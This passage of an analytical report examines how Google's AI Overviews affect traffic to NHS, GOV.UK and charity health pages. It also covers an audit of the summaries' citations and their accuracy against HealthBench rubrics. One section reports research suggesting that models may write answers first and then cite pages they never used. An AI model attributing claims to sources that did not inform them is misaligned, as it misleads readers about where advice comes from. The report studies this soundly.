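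GOV.UK, the British government's main website, had 1 billion visits in 2025, about two-thirds of them from search engines, according to Government Digital Service's *How people used GOV.UK in 2025* (2026). The count excludes people who decline analytics cookies, and the review includes no total for 2024. Comparisons with earlier years would also need care because the site finished switching to new analytics software in July 2024, a month before AI Overviews reached Britain. But the new software had by then been counting page views for nearly two years, according to Government Digital Service's *A year of Google Analytics 4 on GOV.UK* (2025), so a consistent series probably exists.

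Google's share of visits to US federal websites fell by 2.3 percentage points, according to figures Pixel Envy took from the government's public analytics. This suggests a smaller loss, but it compares 2024 with only about the first half of 2025. The share is also hard to interpret because it depends on visits from other sources. If those had stayed constant, a fall of about 9% in visits from Google would have produced this change. The figure is also an average across all federal services, including many that people look up by name.

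The NHS publishes the most useful first-hand numbers, though not as a continuous series. Its website had an estimated 1.2 billion visits in the year before November 2022 (Digital Health, *NHS website registers an estimated 1.2 billion visits in past year*, 2022) and 701 million in 2024 (NHS England, *Searches for NHS advice on childhood illnesses surge in 2024*, 2025). AI Overviews can explain very little of this 42% fall, because they were present for less than five months of that period. Much of the fall probably reflects the end of pandemic demand.

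NHS England did not release a total with its annual list of popular pages for 2025. Its *People searching NHS advice on high blood pressure skyrocketed last year* (2026) emphasizes a 36% rise in visits to one page, but visits to most of the other pages that can be compared fell.

| NHS page | Visits in the year before November 2022 (millions) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | not listed | 3.7 | 2.3 |
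| ADHD | 3.3 | 3.6 | outside the top ten |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | not listed | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| High cholesterol | not listed | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Urinary tract infection | not listed | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Chickenpox | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| High blood pressure | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The blood pressure page ranked 30th in 2024 with 1.5 million visits, so about thirty condition pages had at least that many. In 2025 only six did. If NHS England ranked the same kinds of pages in both years, the decline was broad, and it happened during the first full year of AI Overviews in Britain.

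Outbreaks explain part of the decline, because the pages on hand, foot and mouth disease and slapped cheek syndrome drew unusually many readers in 2024. But the page on high cholesterol, which is not infectious, also lost about 23% of its visits. The ADHD page fell from 3.6 million visits to at most about 1.3 million, the figure for the page in tenth place. A drop that steep may mean that the NHS reorganized its pages on the subject.

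The summaries probably do not explain all of the lost traffic. Between 2022 and 2024, visits to the chickenpox page fell by nearly half and visits to the blood pressure page by about 60%, mostly before British users had AI Overviews. Even after rising in 2025, visits to the blood pressure page were barely half their 2022 level.

Current traffic figures are hard to find for the CDC and for MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health site for the public, although in 2013 MedlinePlus directed readers to counts of its page requests and visitors. Press accounts of lost traffic concentrate on charities and commercial publishers and don't mention the World Health Organization.

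### Other explanations for the losses

Chatbots are the most serious rival explanation, because they answer the same questions as AI Overviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study of 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots in the tools' first year. Their searching hardly changed for about five months, then declined, eventually to 21.7% below its earlier level. Searches that began with question words fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady.

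A charity whose readers moved to chatbots would therefore see much the same pattern as Blood Cancer UK, with fewer visits to factual pages and little change on the hub. The page-by-page losses don't show whether readers stopped at Google's summary or asked ChatGPT. The mental health charity Mind told McPhee that its research found 60% of people were turning to chatbots for mental health support.

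Chatbots also send few people to the sites they use. Similarweb (2026) estimates that nhs.uk received 89,400 visits from chatbots in January 2026. In 2024, the site averaged about 58 million visits a month from all sources. Most people who get NHS advice through chatbots will never appear in the site's records, so referrals don't measure how many people get advice this way.

Click rates have also fallen on searches that have no summary. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tracked more than 3,100 queries for 42 clients. Click-through rates fell by 61% on queries with AI Overviews and by 41% on queries without them. If the second figure represents what would have happened to both groups anyway, the summaries removed a further 34% or so of the remaining clicks:

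1 − (0.39 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 34%

This is close to the experimental result, but the same calculation on Ahrefs data gives about 57%. Stan Ventures' *Google AI Overviews Slash Website Traffic, New Data Shows* reports that between December 2023 and December 2025 the top result's click-through rate fell from 7.3% to 1.6% on queries that trigger summaries, and from 7.6% to 3.9% on other searches for information. Google chooses which queries get summaries, so in both comparisons the two groups of queries may differ in other ways. In both, clicks also fell by at least 40% on searches where no summary appeared, a decline that would have to be explained before attributing a site's whole loss to AI Overviews.

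Changes in ranking can increase traffic as well as reduce it. Mackereth and Foong observe that Google has made forums more visible since 2022, and more so since it expanded its partnership with Reddit. Google's ranking may therefore partly explain the 86% rise in views of Blood Cancer UK's forum, alongside what Keightley calls a "growing appetite for lived experience".

News can change a single page's traffic more than the summaries do. Weekly visits to GOV.UK's travel advice for India rose from 1,500 to 54,000 during the tensions with Pakistan in May 2025, Government Digital Service reported. Over the winter of 2024–25, the NHS page on norovirus had more than a million visits, while views of its COVID-19 symptoms page fell by 58%, according to Health Business' *Norovirus searches reach over 1 million on NHS website*. Changes to a site can also affect its traffic. Downs and Cohen found that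 website relaunches and standout events explained several of the gains among cultural organizations, but a badly handled relaunch can also lose readers.

Ruby Harrison-Stock, who manages digital experience at Save the Children, told McPhee that the charity didn't think it was possible to isolate the effect of AI, because search behavior, algorithms and platforms were all changing at once. PPC Land, by contrast, treats the charities as an unusually clean test of that effect, free of the complications in publishers' data. This is hard to accept, because although charities escape swings in the advertising market, chatbots, changes in ranking and awareness campaigns affect their traffic too.

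Some evidence points to the summaries in particular. In *Google Launches AI Overviews in the UK*, Torchbox reported that search traffic from the United States had already fallen for its clients with American readers, typically on health and other high-risk subjects, before the summaries reached Britain. A site redesign would normally affect readers in both countries, but Torchbox gave no figures and did not say what happened to the same clients' British traffic. Torchbox's report and Agarwal and Sen's experiment together make it likely that the summaries caused a substantial part of the losses on condition pages, though the published records are not enough to determine how large a part.

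### An illustration with NHS pages

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size to expect. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured these losses. Mackereth and Foong studied search terms for NHS content and found that about 70% of terms about conditions triggered AI Overviews in Britain, compared with about 15% of terms about medicines. Suppose that each summary removes 38% of clicks, as in the original version of Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The expected loss of visits from Google is the share of terms with a summary multiplied by that percentage:

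Conditions: 0.70 × 38% ≈ 27%

Medicines: 0.15 × 38% ≈ 6%

The calculation assumes that every term produces the same number of impressions and would attract clicks at the same rate without summaries. It also assumes that NHS pages have an average rank and that their readers behave like the Americans in the experiment.

These assumptions affect the estimate substantially. If terms with summaries would have attracted only half as many clicks as other terms even without the summaries, the estimated loss for conditions falls to about 20%. If NHS pages always ranked first, it rises to about a third, because the first result in the experiment lost nearly half its clicks. If a third of visitors arrive by routes other than search, as on GOV.UK, a 27% loss of search visits reduces total visits by 18%. Torchbox's traffic data end in June 2025, and the share of terms with summaries may well have grown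 since.

The 27% matches the drop that The Brain Tumour Charity reported, but this is a coincidence. The charity compared two years that both had summaries and counted traffic to its whole site, while the calculation compares searches with summaries to the same searches without them.

The gap between conditions and medicines could help separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of chatbots better than any of the published records do. People can ask a chatbot about ibuprofen as easily as about shingles, so a move to chatbots should reduce visits to both medicine and condition pages. AI Overviews should reduce visits to condition pages several times as much as visits to medicine pages. The NHS could compare the two using its monthly visits from Google since early 2024. It could also include its interactive tools, such as the body mass index calculator, because searches for those rarely trigger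 a summary.

### What a lost visit costs

A health publisher loses advertising revenue when it loses a visit, while a charity or government department usually loses the chance to tell the reader something else. The Department for Education gives the example of a teenager leaving school who doesn't know to search for apprenticeships or T Levels, the technical qualifications that students in England can take at 16. A well-designed service shows her options she had never heard of. Young people who have been in care may also not know they are entitled to certain kinds of support. The department's designers worry more about answers that are incomplete "in ways that matter" than about false ones. They now ask whether each paragraph they publish would still be safe if a machine extracted it from the page.

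A visit to a charity's website may also put the reader in touch with a helpline nurse or other patients for the first time. Some visitors later become donors. PPC Land argues that donations to The Brain Tumour Charity, though steady now, may fall later because many supporters first encounter a charity through its information pages. This is plausible, but no charity has published figures that show it. Site owners also learn from visits. The Government Digital Service uses its analytics to find out what people need, and it learns less about those who get their answers elsewhere.

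Lee Batchelor of the Mental Health Foundation is less worried. He told McPhee that if somebody finds trusted, evidence-based information that helps them without visiting the charity's website, that is "still a positive outcome and very much part of our mission". He added that the people who do visit often seem to arrive with a clearer purpose. NHS England's *NHS.UK roadmap* similarly describes a move from a standalone website to a set of services that also reach people through search engines and AI tools. Robin Hayden, a reader who commented on the Department for Education's account, wrote that the government's carefully designed journey can feel like an obstacle to someone in a hurry, and that the dip in traffic may show that people had always wanted a short answer.

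This view is strongest when the charity's own advice reaches the reader through the summary. Save the Children says its appearances in AI Overviews rose by 303% in a year, but did not give the starting number. UK Fundraising (2026) reports a comparison of large British charities, covering searches where a charity ranked and a summary appeared. The British Red Cross did best, with summaries citing it in about 27% of those searches. In the other 73% or so, the charity appeared in the ordinary results but the summary did not cite it, although the summary may have given the same advice from another source.

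## An audit of 3,611 health questions: sources, support and accuracy

Traffic records can't show whether a summary's advice is good. In the audit that produced the bumped-head example, Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University in Illinois checked which pages the summaries cited, whether those pages supported the statements attached to them, and how well the answers met doctors' expectations.

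The questions came from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing language models. Doctors wrote a marking scheme, or rubric, for each one. The team kept the 3,611 English conversations about a health problem and dropped administrative tasks such as writing up a patient note. Between September 16 and 18, 2026, they submitted each question to Google word for word, with the location set to the United States. They saved the AI Overview and the first five ordinary results, leaving out videos. One search failed, and 3,481 of the other 3,610, or 96.4%, produced an AI Overview.

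These questions are much longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words and a maximum of 899. Of these, 1,445 came from conversations with several turns, so Google received the user's messages strung together without the replies in between. Since longer queries trigger summaries more often, the 96.4% rate is probably too high for health searches in general. To see whether length affected the other results, the team repeated the main analyses on 1,714 single-turn questions of 44 words or fewer, and most results barely changed.

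### Which pages the summaries cited

The summaries cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results for the same question. On average, a summary left out nearly three of the five pages that Google ranked highest, although it usually cited eight or nine pages. About 73% of the pages that summaries cited were not in the top five, but this figure is less informative because some of those pages may have ranked sixth or seventh.

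Commercial health publishers made up a larger share of the summaries' citations than of the ordinary results, while most of the large academic and government sites made up a smaller share. Because the summaries cited more pages in total, a site needed 64% more appearances to keep its share.

| Website | Appearances in the top five results | Citations in summaries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readable pages | 14,443 | 23,657 | +64% |
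| Ubie (a symptom checker) | 129 | 329 | +155% |
| WebMD | 200 | 471 | +136% |
| Healthline | 181 | 416 | +130% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 1,748 | 2,965 | +70% |
| CDC | 495 | 689 | +39% |
| Mayo Clinic | 839 | 929 | +11% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 1,158 | 1,119 | −3% |
| NHS | 442 | 364 | −18% |

The institutions lost some of their share because the lists of sources were longer. A site that appears once in a list of five has 20% of the list, but a site that appears once in a list of nine has only 11%. The CDC lost share this way even though it appeared more often. The NHS, however, appeared less often in the longer lists, and list length doesn't explain why citations of the three commercial sites more than doubled. The searches came from the United States, so they are weak evidence of how the NHS fares in Britain.

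The combined share of the three commercial sites rose from only 3.5% to 5.1%, while that of the nine large institutional sites in the audit's list fell from 37% to 29%. Most of the lost share must therefore have gone to sites outside the twelve most common. The figure for the National Institutes of Health combines research papers in the agency's databases with pages written for the public, so it doesn't measure public guidance alone.

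The team scored the quality of the pages using two established checklists for health websites. Under the JAMA benchmarks, named after the medical journal that published them, a page gets one point each for a credentialed author, references, disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest, and dates. The team also took two items from the longer HONcode list: whether the page has a qualified author or an institution behind it, and whether it presents itself as a supplement to a doctor's care. A computer script scored the pages and agreed with human coders on 84% of 174 judgments across 29 pages. That figure may be slightly too high, because the team had adjusted the script's rules using the same pages.

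The ordinary results scored higher on four of the six items, but the differences were small. The largest was for having a qualified author or institution, which averaged 64% for ordinary results and 59% for pages cited in summaries, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. This partly overlaps with the finding about websites, because the script gave this point automatically to government and university pages. The script could not read videos or threads on Reddit and Quora. If these make up a larger share of the summaries' citations than of the top five results, the comparison makes the summaries' sources look better than they are.

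Both checklists measure openness about how a page was made. *High tibial osteotomy*, a review of web pages about a knee operation, notes that a HONcode seal does not endorse a page's accuracy. *The Value of Web-Based Patient Education Materials on Transarterial Chemoembolization*, a review of pages about a liver cancer treatment, found that certified websites had higher JAMA scores but not significantly better content. Only nine of the websites were certified, so the review could easily have missed a real difference in content. Even so, a gap of a few percentage points on these checklists is weak evidence that the summaries' sources gave worse medical advice.

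Overall, 9.4% of summaries cited no sources. The share was 17.6% for high-risk questions and 6.4% for low-risk ones. HealthBench does not rate risk, so the team grouped its seven themes by the probable harm of a poor answer and counted two as high-risk, emergency referrals and questions that need a sufficiently detailed reply. Question length seems to explain much of the difference. Questions whose summaries lacked citations averaged 74 words, against 41 for the rest. Among the short single-turn questions, the gap was much smaller, but summaries for high-risk questions still lacked citations more often (7.5%, against 4.3% for low-risk ones).

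### Whether the cited pages supported the statements

Google attaches citations to individual paragraphs and bullet points, so the audit counted each as one statement, for a total of 24,060. About 18% were headings or conversational text, and 21% stated facts without any citation. For another 11%, at least one cited page would not load and the pages that did load did not support the statement, so the team recorded no verdict. That left 12,175 statements, about half the total, to check against their sources.

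HallOumi, a free classifier from the company Oumi, checked the statements against their cited pages. It processed each page in overlapping sections and estimated the probability that a section supported a given sentence. A sentence passed if any section of any page cited for it reached 50%, and a statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. By this test, the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements.

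Two people then judged 100 statements by hand, one taking 60 and the other 40. They were more generous than the classifier.

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: supported (67) | 51 | 16 |
| Humans: not supported (33) | 3 | 30 |

HallOumi recognized 51 of the 67 supported statements (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (a specificity of 90.9%). Because it missed many supported statements and wrongly passed only a few unsupported ones, its figure of 47.1% is probably too low. Epidemiologists have long corrected for such errors in screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when a machine does the grading.

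Suppose that humans would judge a share *s* of all the statements to be supported. HallOumi would pass 76.1% of those, and it would also wrongly pass 9.1% of the others:

0.471 = 0.761 × *s* + 0.091 × (1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives the audit's corrected figure:

*s* = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 ≈ 0.567

An estimated 56.7% of the cited statements were supported by the pages cited for them, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The uncorrected figure comes from thousands of statements and is precise to about one percentage point, but the correction depends on just 100. If HallOumi had recognized 46 of the 67 supported statements instead of 51, the estimate would have been 64%. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the uncertainty grows as the correction's denominator shrinks. A perfect classifier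 would have a denominator of 1. HallOumi's is 0.670, which magnifies errors by about half.

The interval does not cover every source of error. The two people judged different statements, so the audit can't show how often they would have agreed. Also, 11% of statements had no verdict. Including them would have given an uncorrected support rate of 39% if none had support and 56% if all did. The rule that half the sentences are enough also counts some unsupported sentences as supported. But even at the top of the interval, nearly a third of cited statements lacked support from their own citations, so a health agency's name can appear beside advice it never gave.

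Other audits have reported different rates of unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues, for example, found only 11%. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the audit of 3,611 questions needed a separate test of accuracy.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

A HealthBench rubric lists what a good answer should include, with each item worth up to 10 points. It often also lists what the answer should not include, and each of those items subtracts up to 10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. The criteria also belong to categories, such as accuracy and completeness, which have their own scores.

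In an invented example, someone asks how to remove a tick from their leg. The summary recommends using tweezers and cleaning the bite, but it also suggests smothering the tick in petroleum jelly, which health agencies advise against. It doesn't mention symptoms to watch for.

| Criterion | Category | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip the tick close to the skin with fine tweezers and pull steadily | Accuracy | +7 | Yes |
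| Clean the bite afterwards | Completeness | +3 | Yes |
| See a doctor if a rash or fever develops in the following weeks | Completeness | +5 | No |
| Recommends petroleum jelly or a hot match | Accuracy | −8 | Yes |

The summary earns 7 + 3 − 8 = 2 points out of a possible 15, or 13%. Without the 8-point deduction for the petroleum jelly, it would have scored 67%. Its completeness score is 3 out of 8, or 38%, and its accuracy score is −1 out of 7, or −14%. In HealthBench, an individual score can be negative, but the average for a group cannot fall below zero.

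A summary that left out the tweezers would score zero for accuracy even if it said nothing false. An answer that scores 50% may therefore be correct but lack facts that the doctors considered essential. The score does not mean that half of its statements are wrong.

The audit used 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged each criterion separately, following HealthBench's standard procedure.

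### How the summaries scored

Not every rubric contained every type of criterion, so the number of summaries behind each result varies.

| Measure | Summaries graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 3,474 | 38.2% of points |
| Accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% of points |
| Completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% of points |
| Contained an error that the doctors had listed | 2,065 | 22.2% of summaries |
| Met the general criterion of no factual errors | 861 | 93.4% of summaries |
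| Referred the user to care with appropriate urgency | 413 | 94.9% of summaries |

The summaries scored about 54% for accuracy. Missing content accounted for 89% of the 46 percentage points they lost, and false or misleading statements for the other 11%, or roughly 5 points. Their completeness score was lower, at 21.6%.

The 22.2% figure covers only the 2,065 summaries for which the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. About 458 of these made at least one such claim. One listed error was to recommend checking a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Other listed claims were merely inaccurate, so 22.2% is not a rate of dangerous advice. The 458 summaries are 13% of all those graded, but the rest may also contain errors that the doctors did not list.

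Of the summaries that had passed the general check for factual errors, 28% still contained one of the specific errors. Checkers given only a vague instruction to look for mistakes evidently miss many of them. The specific errors were most common on questions that called for a detailed reply (35%) and least common on emergency questions (13%), though both percentages come from only about 150 summaries.

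The summaries did best on emergency referral, advising care with appropriate urgency on 94.9% of the 413 relevant questions and failing on about 21. For a parent deciding whether to go to hospital tonight, this result matters more than the completeness score. It also weakens the idea that the summaries are worst where the danger is greatest, although one failure in twenty would still affect many people at the scale of Google's use.

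Summaries scored lowest on the global health theme, earning 19.5% of the accuracy and completeness points. A good answer to these questions fits the guidelines and resources of the user's country. The team sent every search from a US location, which may have made local answers harder to produce.

### How far to trust the scores

HealthBench's rubrics were designed for chatbots, which usually give longer answers than search summaries and so have more chances to earn points. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 model scored 61% on a sample of 500 HealthBench questions, while the summaries scored 38.2% on a different selection. Agnoli and colleagues report that the summaries did slightly better on accuracy than the older chatbots in the original HealthBench study but worse than the best of them on completeness, as one would expect of short, reasonably careful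 answers. Within the audit, longer summaries scored only slightly higher (correlation 0.14), so length probably doesn't fully explain the summaries' lower score.

People also want summaries to be short. A 283-word answer that omits eight useful points may suit a reader who needs only one point that it includes. It is less suitable if an omitted point is a drug interaction, and the overall completeness score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

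Machine grading adds another uncertainty. The audit compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with doctors' verdicts on 3,000 examples, using a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, slightly above the 0.681 doctors scored when compared with one another. Agreement between doctors is a modest standard, since they disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench's test cases (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*).

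The check also used only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria. The doctors wrote most of the audit's criteria for individual questions, and the list of specific errors depends on these question-specific criteria. A grader can behave differently on the two kinds of criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that another grading model, Gemma-4-31B, was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the shared criteria and more lenient on the question-specific ones.

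A single mistaken verdict is enough to put a summary in the 22.2%. If a grader wrongly reported each listed error 3% of the time, for example, a summary checked for three errors would have about a 9% chance of failing even if it contained none of them. Nobody has measured the actual rate for these items. Doctors could determine it by reading the 458 summaries.

Rubrics can also miss real errors. Farrow and colleagues took answers written by o3, inserted one clinically significant error into each, and graded both versions with the same rubric. The most common outcome was an identical score. Across the HealthBench pairs, the rubric scores separated the original answer from the altered one only a little better than chance, at 0.599 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors to catch, because the doctors who wrote the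 rubrics could not list every wrong number in advance. So the 22.2% may be too high because of the grader and too low because of the rubrics, and the published data don't show which effect is larger.

### Why support and accuracy were unrelated

In the audit, summaries that stuck more closely to their sources were not noticeably more accurate. The correlation between a summary's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, and it was also 0.01 for accuracy alone. On the short single-turn questions the correlation rose to 0.06, which is still negligible. Summaries without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with them.

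Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which could all be partly true. The cited pages may be out of date or differ from the medical consensus, in which case following them closely wouldn't make an answer more accurate. Google's model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, possibly from the same websites, and make little use of the pages it retrieves. Or it may write the answer first and then look for pages that seem to match.

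The last possibility has some experimental support from other models. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the example of a question about the capital of Germany. A model that can already answer the question can cite a page that confirms the answer without having used the page. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by having a small open model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. If the model had been citing the passage it used, those four words should have made no difference.

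In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations changed in this way for 9% to 15% of claims in the three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but for only 3% in the set based on other web pages. The experiment shows that citations can work this way, but the model is far smaller than Google's, so the results don't establish how often this happens in AI Overviews. Comparing Google's model with and without retrieval on the same questions would be a more direct test. Agnoli and colleagues say that their own data can't distinguish between the explanations.

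The two measures are also less related than their names suggest, because the support rate concerns what a summary says and the score mostly reflects what it leaves out. A summary that copied two sentences from the NHS and omitted everything else in the rubric would have perfect support and a poor score. Both measures are noisy too, which pushes any correlation between them towards zero. The average summary with citations had only about four statements to check, and HallOumi disagreed with the human coders on 19 of 100. The audit doesn't report whether poorly supported summaries contain more of the errors that doctors had listed, which would be a more informative comparison.

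The finding means that readers cannot take citations as a sign that a health summary is accurate. Opening the cited pages is still worthwhile because they show what the agency advises.

### Would the displaced pages have done better?

The audit graded the summaries against the doctors' rubrics but did not grade the ordinary results, so it can't show that readers would have been better off with the pages that the summaries push down. The summaries' score of 38.2% looks poor, but a general leaflet from a health agency might score 60% or 20% on the same question. The audit also doesn't show that better sources would produce better answers, although it recommends that Google's model favor academic and government sites. Summaries whose sources scored higher on the HONcode items were only slightly more accurate and complete, with a correlation of 0.10, and for the JAMA items the correlation was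 slightly negative.

Smaller studies suggest that ordinary search results would not necessarily be better than AI answers. In *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google*, Smick, Ayoola and colleagues (2026) put 21 questions about gynecologic cancers to GPT-4 and to Google, taking the top-ranked web page as Google's answer. Four specialists rated 87% of GPT-4's answers as correct or nearly so, compared with 67% of the web pages. They rated 99% of GPT-4's answers as at least adequate in completeness, compared with 63% of the pages. They commented that some pages were accurate but did not answer the question, or made the reader scroll past several stages of cancer to find the relevant one. However, the specialists agreed poorly with one another on accuracy, and the study did not test AI Overviews.

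Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, reached a similar result with 150 yes-or-no questions. Search results gave the correct answer 50% to 70% of the time, and language models about 80%. The search engines scored lower mostly because many pages gave no clear answer. Of the pages that did answer, 80% to 90% were correct. The models tested are now old, and yes-or-no questions favor language models because they always give an answer.

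In both studies, the web pages' main weakness was that they were not written for the particular question. That weakness would be more apparent with HealthBench questions, which include long personal details. A person with a simple question about a tick bite might do just as well with the official page.

The Northwestern team had already collected the text of 14,443 ordinary results. Grading them all would take about four times as many machine verdicts as grading the summaries did. The comparison could be unfair, because a long web page can get credit for a warning in its twentieth paragraph that few readers reach. One solution would be to grade only what a reader sees in the first minute or two of the summary and the page, and to have doctors check a sample of the results.

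## Other audits, and why their results differ

Several other teams have audited AI Overviews, and their results seem to contradict one another. Estimates of how often a summary appears range from 8% to 96% of searches. The audits also disagree on whether the summaries' sources are more or less credible than the ordinary results. One audit found that the cited pages did not support 11% of statements, while the Northwestern audit put the figure at over 40%. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team searched for, what it compared and how it checked.

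### How often a summary appears

Xu and colleagues ran all 55,393 searches that Google listed as trending in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. Only 13.7% produced a summary. About half of the sample was sports searches, of which 9.8% produced a summary. The rate for health searches was 26.6%, but there were only 278 of them.

Searches that began with a question word produced a summary 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest. Questions made up less than 8% of the sample, so they hardly raised the average. If half of the searches had been questions, the same two rates would have given a much higher overall figure:

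(0.5 × 64.7%) + (0.5 × 9.5%) ≈ 37%

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of phrasing more directly in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. They ran 1,000 questions, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", and then keyword versions, such as "first cell phone call". Summaries appeared for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions. This gap of about 10 percentage points is much smaller than the 55-point gap among trending searches, so question words alone probably explain only a little of the larger gap. People who type full questions are also more likely to want an explanation, which a summary can provide.

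The same team's other samples, from December 2025, cover almost the whole range of published rates. Summaries appeared for 8.1% of trending searches, 51.5% of 5,000 real searches from a public collection, and 94.6% of requests for explanations taken from Reddit. The rate can also vary widely within one subject. Xu and colleagues found summaries on 7.5% of trending political searches, while Grossman and colleagues found them on 93.8% of searches asking what a particular American politician was known for.

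The share of searches that return an AI summary has also risen over time. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 11,372 queries in autumn 2024 and again in late summer 2025, so changes in how people search could not affect the result. In the United States, the share rose from 42% to 67%. For health queries in the seven countries that already had AI Overviews, it rose from 51% to about 72%.

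The rate for Covid queries rose from 1% to 66% between two rounds of searches about ten months apart. Aral and colleagues say the change happened "almost overnight" and link it to an order President Trump signed in January 2025, which ended federal efforts to limit Covid misinformation online. Two rounds so far apart cannot show when the change happened or whether the order caused it, and only 74 of the queries were about Covid. Still, the rate rose far more steeply for Covid than for health in general, which suggests that Google had been withholding summaries on Covid and then stopped.

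Three audits focused on health. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, run in April 2025. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026) covers responses to health queries collected in 12 countries in May 2026. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) is a study of Germany done for SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software.

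| Audit | Searches | Share with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Trending searches | 8.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending health searches | 26.6% |
| Zha and Chang | Traditional Chinese medicine | about 42% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Real searches of all kinds | 51.5% |
| Aral and colleagues | Health queries in seven countries, 2025 | about 72% |
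| Deda | Health searches in Germany | over 82% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pregnancy and baby-care questions | 84% |
| Zha and Chang | Common health conditions | about 90% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long, detailed health questions | 96.4% |

The 42% rate in the browser experiment falls in the middle because its participants searched for everything, including shops and login pages. The bottom half of the table is more relevant to public guidance. Someone who types a full question about a common condition will probably see a summary at least four times in five. The lower rate for trending health searches may be a better estimate during an outbreak, when many people search for the latest news.

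Google also generates some summaries it does not display. Hu and colleagues found 157 of them in the code of the results pages they collected. About 16% of the hidden summaries had little to do with the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google's quality check therefore seems to remove some bad answers before anyone sees them.

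### Whether the sources are better or worse than the ordinary results

Xu and colleagues rated websites with PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sources in summaries averaged 0.732, while the links on the rest of the first page averaged 0.611.

The second average covers every link the crawler collected from the page, about 32 per search, and half of those led to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. Grossman and colleagues counted only the ranked results, about nine links per search. When Xu and colleagues compared the summaries with just the top of the page, the advantage disappeared.

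| Links compared with the summary | Average score of those links | Average score of the summary's sources |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

Readers click mostly on the first few links, and those were slightly more credible than the summaries' sources.

Aral and colleagues found that summaries cited fewer high-credibility websites and more low-credibility ones than the ordinary results did. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets. The ratings covered only about a fifth of the websites in their data, and Aral and colleagues counted "medium" credibility as low. Xu and colleagues argue that such broad categories hide differences between websites in the same class. This cannot fully explain why the two audits differ, because Xu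 and colleagues repeated their own full-page comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality scores, and the summaries still scored higher than the ordinary results.

The two audits also differ in their queries, countries and dates. The choice of links to compare may matter more, since changing it alone reverses the result in Xu and colleagues' data. Testing this would require applying the same rating and the same definition of ordinary results to both sets of searches.

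News ratings are a poor guide to health pages because they apply to a whole website. A reviewed page on infant fever gets the same rating as a press release on the same site. Xu and colleagues also had only 74 health summaries, containing 509 rated citations. The Northwestern audit scored individual pages from thousands of health searches and found the top five ordinary results slightly better than the pages cited in AI summaries.

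Hu and colleagues manually rated the credibility of the 144 most common websites in their sample. They rated government bodies, hospitals, medical associations and scientific journals high, and social media and online shops low. Low-credibility sites supplied 17% of the links in the summaries and 35% of the links in ordinary results. This favors the summaries, but the comparison covers the whole list of ordinary results and seems to include only about three links per summary, the number Google displays before the reader asks for more.

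These health findings would all make sense if the summaries avoided much of the weak material lower on the results page but did not improve on the first few links. The summaries may now give better sources to readers who used to click on the tenth result, but probably not to those who used to open the first.

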